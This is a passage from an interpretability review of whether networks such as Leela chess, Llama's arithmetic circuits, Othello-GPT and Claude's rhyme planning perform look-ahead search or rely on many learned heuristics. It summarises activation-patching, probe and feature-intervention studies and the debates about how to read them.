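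In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect the probability of the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a copy of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that ruined Leela's move but barely affected the weak network's output. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time.

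They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison excludes the landing square of the present move and the square that had been changed.

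One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the later landing square back to the present one. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention patterns. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so this head can't be the only route.

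The researchers found other heads that follow how particular pieces move: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the player's second move, they blocked the information flowing out of that move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the same flow in heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use information about what the piece could do after it arrives.

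Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the player's next move would land:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here t₁ is the square where the player's current move lands, and t₃ is the square where their next move lands, after the opponent's reply. The activations on square y are h_y, the parameters U, V and c are learned in training, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, but only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights.

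These results are good evidence of look-ahead in the sense used here, because information about a later move affects the present one. They are weaker evidence of a general look-ahead algorithm. In discussion of the results, p.b. argued that a network that had memorized the pattern "knight to g6, then rook to h4" would also have to check that the rook can use h4, so interfering with h4 would disrupt the pattern too. Jenner replied that the same attention heads work across a broad range of positions, which suggests that the network uses shared mechanisms rather than a separate rule for every combination. But Jenner also reported that these mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

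### Longer lines and second options

In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz extended these tests to the seventh half-move. A half-move is one turn by one player, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. Patching the landing square of the fifth half-move affected Leela's choice in most groups of puzzles. Patching that of the seventh had a small effect, and a probe for the seventh did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, so seven half-moves is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

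L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh half-moves. It responds most strongly when the opponent recaptures on the square where the player just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. It responds to this pattern both at the start of a line and further along, which is some evidence of a reusable mechanism. But the mechanism is selective. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. In puzzles where all three landing squares are different, no single head has a strong effect.

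A player who calculates has to consider the opponent's replies. A probe can decode these replies from Leela's activations, but patching the squares they land on has no significant direct effect, which is hard to explain if the network looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles for patching to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse.

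Cruz also tested whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line. The test used puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted a clear continuation after both. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met these conditions. Disrupting the landing square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

This is the best evidence that Leela compares lines, but the comparison may be very simple. The policy output's probabilities add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. The result could come from two separate calculations, each scoring one first move partly by its continuation. The move with the higher score would then get the higher probability. By the definition used here, that would be a narrow kind of search if the scores depend on predicted outcomes, but not if they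 depend on memorized multi-move patterns. Cruz writes that the study can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea of separate calculations in a newer Leela network. The study broke the network's computation down into features, internal signals that often correspond to something recognizable, such as a square that a knight can reach. For each position, the researchers listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most likely moves. The two lists overlapped by 7.05% on average, above the 0.17% expected by chance but still low. So the network seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel and combine the results at the end.

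Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines of play, but thought it quite unlikely that the network contains a search whose goal someone could replace. Any search there would probably depend on many rules specific to chess. So even a clear finding of search in Leela would not show the general, redirectable search that some safety arguments are about.

### The test with composed problems

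In September 2024, p.b. tried to separate calculation from pattern recognition by comparing Leela's two outputs, its choice of move and its estimate of the chance of winning. If Leela chooses the first move of a forced checkmate because it has calculated ahead to the checkmate, the estimate should be high. Recognizing a promising kind of move can also lead it to the right choice, but without a high estimate.

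For this test, p.b. scraped 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers make the solutions hard to guess, and the positions look unlike ordinary games, so memorized patterns should help less. p.b. removed problems with made-up rules and checked the solutions with the engine Stockfish, which left 54,424 problems in which White moves and wins. In many of them, White is so far ahead that several moves win and the difficulty is finding the fastest, which Leela was never trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

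Leela found the first move in a little over half of the problems. Longer checkmates are harder for a person or a search program because there are more moves to calculate, but Leela solved them more often than shorter ones. When it found the first move, its predicted chance of winning was around 40% regardless of the checkmate's length. When it missed the move, the prediction was around 30%, and p.b. thought that even this gap might come from differences between the two groups of problems.

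The value output also depended heavily on material, the total worth of each side's pieces. Even in the problems Leela solved, the average predicted chance of winning fell to zero when White was far behind in material, though a player who had seen the forced win would ignore the deficit.

To p.b., these results suggest that Leela recognizes several tactical motifs and evaluates them as a possible attack, without working out the winning line. This would explain how it can choose the right move without rating a win as near certain. Jenner and colleagues report in the final version of their paper that their results also hold for the value output, so it is hard to dismiss the test by arguing that look-ahead helps only the policy output.

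The depth result is weaker evidence. p.b. suggested that shorter problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves in which to show an idea. If so, longer problems have more obvious first moves, and the trend could appear even if Leela did some calculation. Any lookahead by Leela would also be limited to about seven half-moves. That is enough for a mate in four, but a mate in five takes nine, so even perfect lookahead within the limit would not reach the end of the longer checkmates. The shorter ones are the better test, and the value output was no more confident about those.

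Jenner answered that p.b.'s problems may be so hard that Leela often fails to work out the position and finds the first move partly by luck, because a natural-looking move happens to be right. Jenner's own study used only problems that the weak network failed, so Leela's success was better evidence that it had detected something less obvious. Jenner predicted that on p.b.'s problems the weak network would often give the right first move a fair chance, the patching effects would be smaller, and Leela would get some of the later moves wrong even after a correct start.

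These predictions would be easy to check, and the last one matters most. If Leela finds the first move but then plays the wrong moves, p.b.'s test shows only that Leela doesn't calculate in positions that are too hard for it. p.b. had considered filtering the problems with a weaker network, but worried that critics would call the result unfair, since filtering would select the problems that such networks are bad at.

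p.b. and Jenner disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. p.b. accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with a general look-ahead algorithm that occasionally helps, but thought the test ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's success. Jenner found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but did not think a test on such hard problems could rule out a larger role. Jenner seems right about that, though the low winning estimates are evidence against the idea that Leela usually detects the checkmates it starts.

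### How the answer changes from layer to layer

Sandmann and colleagues later tested how Leela's playing strength changes across its layers. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and read the policy output from what remained. They then ran a tournament between these cut-off versions and rated them on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player. The version that ended at layer 5 was rated 993, the one that ended at layer 10 was rated 1,082, and the complete network was rated 2,268. Most of the strength therefore appears in the last few layers.

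The middle layers' ranking of moves has almost no relation to the final ranking, so the network doesn't gradually become surer of an early favorite. In one puzzle, the cut-off versions first preferred queen moves, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and the complete network chose the winning knight sacrifice. This sequence looks like increasingly sophisticated heuristics, but the timing of the answer is only weak evidence against search, as it was for the maze routes that appeared all at once.

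Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", which the network solves in its intermediate layers but then gets wrong, and repeated Jenner's tests on them. The later landing square still had an unusually large effect, L12H12 still carried information back from it, and a probe could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Yet the network chose another move, usually a quiet one. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those, roughly 2,000, are mates in two.

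Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play in the late layers. When they changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The researchers also ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these positions. It put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target was not the cause.

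A network that misses a mate in two may still have used information about the checkmate, so its outputs are not reliable evidence that it doesn't look ahead. But missing the mate is evidence against search as the main decision procedure, because a search that had reached the checkmate and scored it properly would not prefer a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues describe a look-ahead algorithm whose answer is overridden by a preference for safety. However, p.b. thinks their tests can't distinguish an algorithm from multi-move patterns, so patterns that favor safety could instead be outweighing patterns that favor a sacrifice.

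The network compares moves much more reliably when an outside program plays them first than it does in a single pass. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and ran the network on each resulting position would therefore nearly always have picked the better one.

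Lin and colleagues describe an even clearer failure. In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the newer network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a different capture at 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn that was irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. Switching off only the feature that registers the pawn had nearly the same effect. The network seems to have judged a defensive threat differently without the pawn. An algorithm that played out the queen move would have found checkmate with or without the pawn.

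This is only one chess position, and the same study also reports a case that fits Jenner's look-ahead results. The network's features don't show which method it uses either. In a related network, *Chessformer* (2026) found many features that correspond to tactical motifs such as forks and pins, located on the squares involved. A bag of heuristics would need such features, but a look-ahead algorithm might too, because it has to recognize a good position when it reaches one.

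### What would decide between the two accounts

Leela's strength can't come from comparing every possible line. At 30 moves per position, there are about 22 billion lines of seven half-moves. A pass that used all 109 million weights once on each of the 64 squares would perform about 7 billion multiplications, fewer than one for every three lines. Any search inside the network must therefore be very selective, using learned patterns to pick the few lines worth following. It is still unknown whether Leela follows those lines with a general rule, and how much that contributes to its play.

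To answer the first question by experiment, researchers would need to control the training data, as in p.b.'s thought experiment about withheld checkmates. They could train a new copy of the network without any position in which a bishop drops back to block a rook's checkmate, while keeping positions with ordinary bishop moves and unblocked rook checkmates. They would then test it on pairs of positions that differ only in whether the block is possible. Only a network that works through the moves should reject the sacrifice when the bishop can block. To allow for Jenner's point that generalization comes in degrees, they could withhold blocks on one square in the first run, on a whole file in the second and everywhere on the board in the third. The results would show how far the network's rule extends.

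p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead algorithm should carry over to them better than patterns learned from competitive play. This would be cheaper but harder to interpret, as p.b. acknowledged. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition than to search.

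To answer the second question, researchers could disable the known look-ahead routes during ordinary games and measure how much weaker the network becomes. They would have to disable several at once, because similar features in different layers can do the same job. In the position with the missed checkmate, Lin and colleagues blocked the information about a supporting bishop in three features, and the probability of the queen move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. When they pushed those features strongly in the opposite direction, the probability fell to 0.7%. Researchers would also need to control for the heads' other uses, since a head that follows rook moves probably helps with simple threats too. If the network lost little strength in ordinary games but failed on Jenner's puzzles, look-ahead would be a specialized skill in a network that mostly recognizes patterns.

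## Arithmetic and Othello solved by many small rules

The chess results leave open how much a network can do with learned patterns alone. Arithmetic and Othello are easier to study because their rules are simple and researchers can check every answer. Neither task needs search. A sum has one right answer, and the Othello network only has to name legal moves, not good ones. Studies of these tasks can therefore show how much a bag of heuristics can do, but they can't show that networks solve planning tasks the same way.

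### Subtracting 68 from 226

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how language models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Their main example, Llama3-8B, writes a three-digit number as a single token, so it must produce the whole answer in one forward pass. With numbers up to 300, it gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of whole-number divisions and 84% of multiplications.

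The researchers used activation patching between pairs of problems, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, to find the parts of the model that compute the answer. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. The MLP layers, which process each position separately, then compute the answer there. Probes could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

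An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in its input and, when active, can raise the scores of certain output tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operator. Most of them follow simple rules:

- Range rules respond when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in some interval. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
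- Remainder rules respond to numbers that leave a certain remainder, for instance results divisible by 8.
- Digit rules respond to patterns such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Equality rules respond when the two numbers are the same. In subtraction, such a neuron raises the score of 0.

A neuron counted as matching a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the rule covers. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one rule.

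None of these rules identifies 158 by itself, but a few together can. The rule for 150 to 180 is real, but suppose three others cover results from 130 to 160, results that end in 8, and results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each rule adds one point to every number it covers, 158 gets four points, 152 and 155 get three each, and no other number gets more than two. If either range rule or the remainder rule fails, 158 still has the most points, but if the last-digit rule fails, it ties with 152 and 155. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, with different strengths.

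The model scores every possible answer and usually picks the one with the highest score. This is not search in the sense used here, because the model doesn't predict what would follow from any of the answers.

Nikankin and colleagues tested their account by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. They also used each problem's numbers and answer to predict which rules should matter for it. In the model Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

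Pythia's developers also published snapshots from its training. The rules were already the main mechanism in the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, at step 23,000 of 143,000, and they built up gradually from there. The researchers saw nothing like p.b.'s turning point from stored knowledge to an algorithm.

### Addition on a clock

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on arithmetic in language models into a heuristic camp and an algorithmic one. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, belong to the algorithmic camp, although two of their three models are the same as Nikankin's. They found that the models represent a number a roughly as a combination of these quantities:

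$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first quantity places the number on a line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle that takes T steps to go around, so numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a point on that circle. Combining the line with a circle gives a helix. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even.

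The model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, a method Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. For example, on the circle with period 10, moving 8 steps from 6 leads to 4, the last digit of 14.

A single circle is not precise enough. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, for a small network that does clock-like addition, that the right answer's neighbors also get high scores, so the network combines several circles. As an illustration, suppose each circle scores a candidate c by the cosine of its angle from the right answer s:

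$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi (c-s)}{T}$$

The right answer scores 4. A number one away scores almost 1 on the largest circle but −1 on the smallest, and totals 1.12 across all four. A number ten away totals 3.81, because it falls on the same point as the right answer on the three smaller circles. If all the circles counted equally, a noisy version of this method should miss by ten more often than by one.

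Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching it into GPT-J in place of a number's real activations. At the best layer, the helix had about 86% of the real activations' effect in restoring the right answer's score. Attention heads there bring the two numbers' helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. The researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. They also say the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods the models use, since the evidence for it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B.

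The two accounts mostly describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that responds to even results follows a remainder rule, and it can also be part of the circle with period 2. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connects the two accounts through 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron alone is a rough rule, but the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the right place on their circle. Switching off all 28 lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off only the two neurons for odd and even results moved probability to neighboring numbers of the wrong parity.

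The same neurons help the model work out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied this intermediate state into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The mechanism works for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, so it is more general than "bag of heuristics" suggests.

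Whether the rules amount to an algorithm is still disputed. Nikankin and colleagues think the circles are only part of a larger mix of rules, and that a robust algorithm would not fail as often as Llama does. One reply comes from a commenter discussing similar results for Othello, who points out that each element of a standard parallel circuit for addition performs a trivial logical operation and doesn't look like an algorithm. The circuit still implements one, because a short recipe generates all its elements for numbers of any length. The circles also have a short recipe (repeat the same rotation for each period), but Llama's ranges and digit patterns have no obvious one.

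### Cheap shortcuts first

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and add more complex ones only when they have to. They trained two models on up to 64,800 multiplications of numbers with three to five digits, and measured accuracy for each digit of the answer. Accuracy was over 95% for the first and last digits, but fell to around 10% in the middle, about the same as guessing.

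The product 93 × 47 = 4,371 shows why. The last digit depends only on 3 × 7, so a rule that uses those two digits always predicts it correctly. The leading digits 9 and 4 put the product between 3,600 and 4,851, so the first digit must be 3 or 4. The tens digit depends on all four input digits, because it is the last digit of 9 × 7 + 3 × 4 + 2 = 77, where 2 is the carry from 3 × 7. Deng and colleagues calculated how well the best rule with a given number of input digits could predict each output digit. When rules could use only a few input digits, the results had the same U shape as the models' accuracy.

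This is good evidence about which digits are hard, but weaker evidence about how the models compute them, because Deng and colleagues measured accuracy and did not examine the models' internal workings. A network that had half learned ordinary long multiplication would also make more errors on the middle digits, where most of the partial products and carries come together.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

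If a model used different rules for each way of writing a problem, investigators would have to list the rules for each one separately. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*) compared symbolic problems, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found that the rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Llama-3-8B kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when they left 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer unchanged and set the other neurons in the later MLP layers to average values.

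The model solved some problems in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But the copied activations may already contain the finished answer, so the experiment is better evidence that the formats share the last stage of the computation than that they share all of it.

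### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing disks on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's disks between the new disk and another of the player's own. The trapped disks then flip to the player's color. Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves in random games, with no board in its input.

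The network nevertheless represents the board. Researchers at first could not read the colors of the disks with linear probes, but others succeeded by probing for whether each disk belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Someone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network has no simple representation of the board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, showed that the network uses this representation. Simple edits to it made the network predict moves that are legal in the edited position, with almost no errors.

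In 2024, a group of researchers studied how the network works out the state of the board, and their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics. Under one rule, roughly, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the network treats B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be "theirs". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers then correct the mistake. The network often revises its estimate of a square several times from layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules contribute.

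The network also seems to use many small rules to identify legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of disks that can make a move legal, such as a particular line of opposing disks with one's own disk at the end. In layers 4 to 6, the researchers found neurons that detect 75.2% of these arrangements almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. Switching them off in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there make the move less likely. The researchers could not rule out that the network also runs a compact algorithm.

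The architecture may explain why the network uses rules. The obvious way to compute the board exactly is to replay the game, flipping disks after each of up to 60 moves. But Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and once it has computed the board after one move, only later layers can use the result for the next. Applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best it can do. The Sokoban network doesn't have this limit because it carries its plan from one move to the next, and its training produced something much closer to search.

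Heuristics can work very well for predicting legal Othello moves. Only about 0.01% of the moves Othello-GPT rates most likely are illegal. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines that run through one square, so about a thousand patterns cover every case. In Sokoban, however, whether a push is good can depend on every box and wall in the level, so covering every case could take far more patterns.

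### The errors a bag of heuristics should make

A network that runs an exact algorithm should be right almost everywhere within its range and fail beyond it. A network that relies on a bag of heuristics should make some errors throughout its range, mostly where the answer depends on many parts of the input at once. Its wrong answers should also be similar to the right ones, such as 152 or 155 instead of 158.

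The clearest evidence comes from models that write a number one digit at a time, from left to right. Such a model has to choose the first digit before it has written the digits that might produce a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that these models check only the next column. In 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units are, and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so a model that ignores the units has to guess whether the first digit is 4, with a carry from the units, or 3, without one.

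Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on sets of 100 addition problems with different patterns of carries. Both models did well when the middle digits alone determined whether there was a carry, and struggled when those digits added up to 9, whether or not a carry occurred.

The overall accuracy matches the rule less well. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model using the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6 to 98.0% they measured, but they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so a model that guesses in those cases should be right about 95% of the time. Most of the measured figures are higher, so the models may get some information from the units digits after all.

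The expected errors occur, but they don't prove that a model uses a bag of heuristics. A correct addition algorithm that stopped after one column would fail on the same problems. Strange errors can have other causes, as with the taxi networks that partly lost track of their position.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama solved with 50 that it got wrong, to find what inside the model caused the errors. On average, more rules applied to the failed problems, the opposite of what we would expect if Llama simply had too few rules. But together the rules gave the right answer slightly less support on those problems. Some neurons don't activate on inputs that their rule should cover, and others add too little to the right answer's score.

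### Whether a list of rules can be complete

A complete list of a network's heuristics would be useful to a certifier, but the existing lists have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues could not label 9% of the top neurons and did not classify the less important ones. They chose the categories by looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own ideas on a model by doing this. When Feucht and colleagues switched off every neuron in layer 18 except the 28 they had selected, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, mostly on sums of two large numbers. They suspect that their selection threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

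The neurons' labels also vary somewhat between formats. Naganna and colleagues sorted the rules into families, such as ranges of the result or patterns in its digits, and a neuron could belong to several. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, although the families overlapped substantially.

For a small task, an investigator could test a list of rules by turning it into a program and comparing its answers with the network's on every input. For numbers from 0 to 300, that means 90,601 pairs for each operator. The program should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, since even a pocket calculator, which works differently, gives the same answer as Llama on 97% of additions.

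The investigator could also replace the network's activations with the program's predictions and see whether the network still works. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar in GPT-J. When they replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values from fitted formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. Even if the performance matched perfectly, the result would apply only to the inputs tested.

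Even a complete list of a network's rules would not settle whether it searches. Each of the Sokoban network's kernels looks like a small local rule, and the search appears only when the kernels work together over many steps. A certifier would also have to show how the rules combine. In Llama, many of the arithmetic neurons simply add to the scores of possible answers, so they could contribute little to a search. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers, so a certifier would have to trace what those layers do with it.

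## Do language models choose later words in advance without searching?

A language model can write the sum of two numbers at once, but a rhyming line takes several words, and an early one can make the rhyme at the end easy or awkward. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

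Researchers found a feature for "rabbit" that was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line of a poem. When they suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for unrelated words, such as "green", and in a test on 25 poems the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the reported test of different positions, the intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

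The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, which is good evidence that the model had chosen the ending in advance and wrote toward it. The plan was a single future word, with no stored sequence of words leading to it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model compared "rabbit" with other endings before choosing.

### Two conditions for a plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen turn the rhyme result into a definition. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

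- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the first condition holds. The second probably fails, because the model could predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital.

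A program can meet both conditions without searching. Given the description "someone who handles financial records", it looks up the noun "accountant" and stores it. It then writes "an", because the stored noun begins with a vowel sound, followed by the noun. If someone changes the stored noun to "banker", the program writes "a banker". It never has a second noun to compare with the first, so a no-search certificate for it would be true, even though it chooses the article to suit the noun that follows.

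Probes alone can't establish either condition. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it needs no plan. In a more realistic example, also from Hanna and Ameisen, models continued a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. For some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced that token's activations, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in less than 10% of cases, and usually its original choice did not change.

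### Articles before planned nouns

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on tasks where a short word has to agree with a later one. The main task had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 requiring "a" and 105 requiring "an". All the models did well on "a", which is generally the safer guess in English. The two smallest always predicted "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

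In a second task, the model had to continue sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" or "are" and then the number. Small models wrote "are 1 dog". They subtracted correctly but didn't use the answer early enough to choose the verb.

The researchers then looked, just before the article, for features that represented the planned word. Setting these features to zero in cases the models had solved lowered the probability of "an", and raising them to five times their usual strength in cases the models had failed increased it sharply. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", probably because a model that writes "a" by default can do so without a plan. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not improve the results.

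Much of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" must pass through other features, such as ones that promote "an", because the effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the interventions. That fits the program above, which stores the planned noun in one place and uses it in another.

The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models have such features too, but fewer are active when they get "an" wrong. On a Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and changing those had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that a model learns to plan separately for each kind of task, using different circuits, if the model is large enough and the task is common and important enough in training.

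### Rhymes in open models

The couplet results were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the Qwen-3 models write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Most of the circuits they examined showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of the line, other features made the model look back at the first line and retrieve the sounds it had to rhyme with.

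To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so those features affect the ending. To test for backward planning, they compared the words the model wrote before the new rhyme with those it had written before the old one. With the intervention still in place, the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either set of words, so the changed wording had not made the new rhyme easier to reach.

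In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues report evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines ending in another, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in all the models.

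To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving, for instance, "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model fill in the last word. If the model had originally chosen the earlier words to lead to "trick", those words should still make a word that rhymes with "brick" more likely, even without the line containing "brick". In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than expected by chance.

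The two studies disagree less than it seems. Hanna and Ameisen found a minority of circuits in which a feature for a word like "night" helped produce the phrase "in the night". A model could pass the test used by Maar and colleagues by setting up a rhyme over two or three words, without planning the whole line. In Gemma2 9B, the model whose circuit Maar and colleagues examined most closely, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information in four examples, and they usually mattered toward the end of the line. The open models may therefore set up a rhyme only shortly before reaching it, while Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses its ending before the line starts.

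*Where's the Plan?* tests this more directly by examining where a model stores the rhyme. Nicole Ma and Nick Rui compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could decode the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. They then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at the line break produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the other models, patching all layers there at once produced it at most 7% of the time.

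Those models kept using the last word of the first line. When a prompt ends in "fright", patching in the activations for "fear" tends to make the second line rhyme with "fear" instead. But the same would happen in a model that chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, by attending back to the first. Changing the rhyme by patching the first line's last word is therefore weak evidence of a plan unless the words before the rhyme also change to suit it.

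In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from that word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads, which reproduced 90% of the effect of patching the whole line break. The estimates rest on only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% could plausibly be from 48 to 78%. Maar and colleagues also found that changing the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

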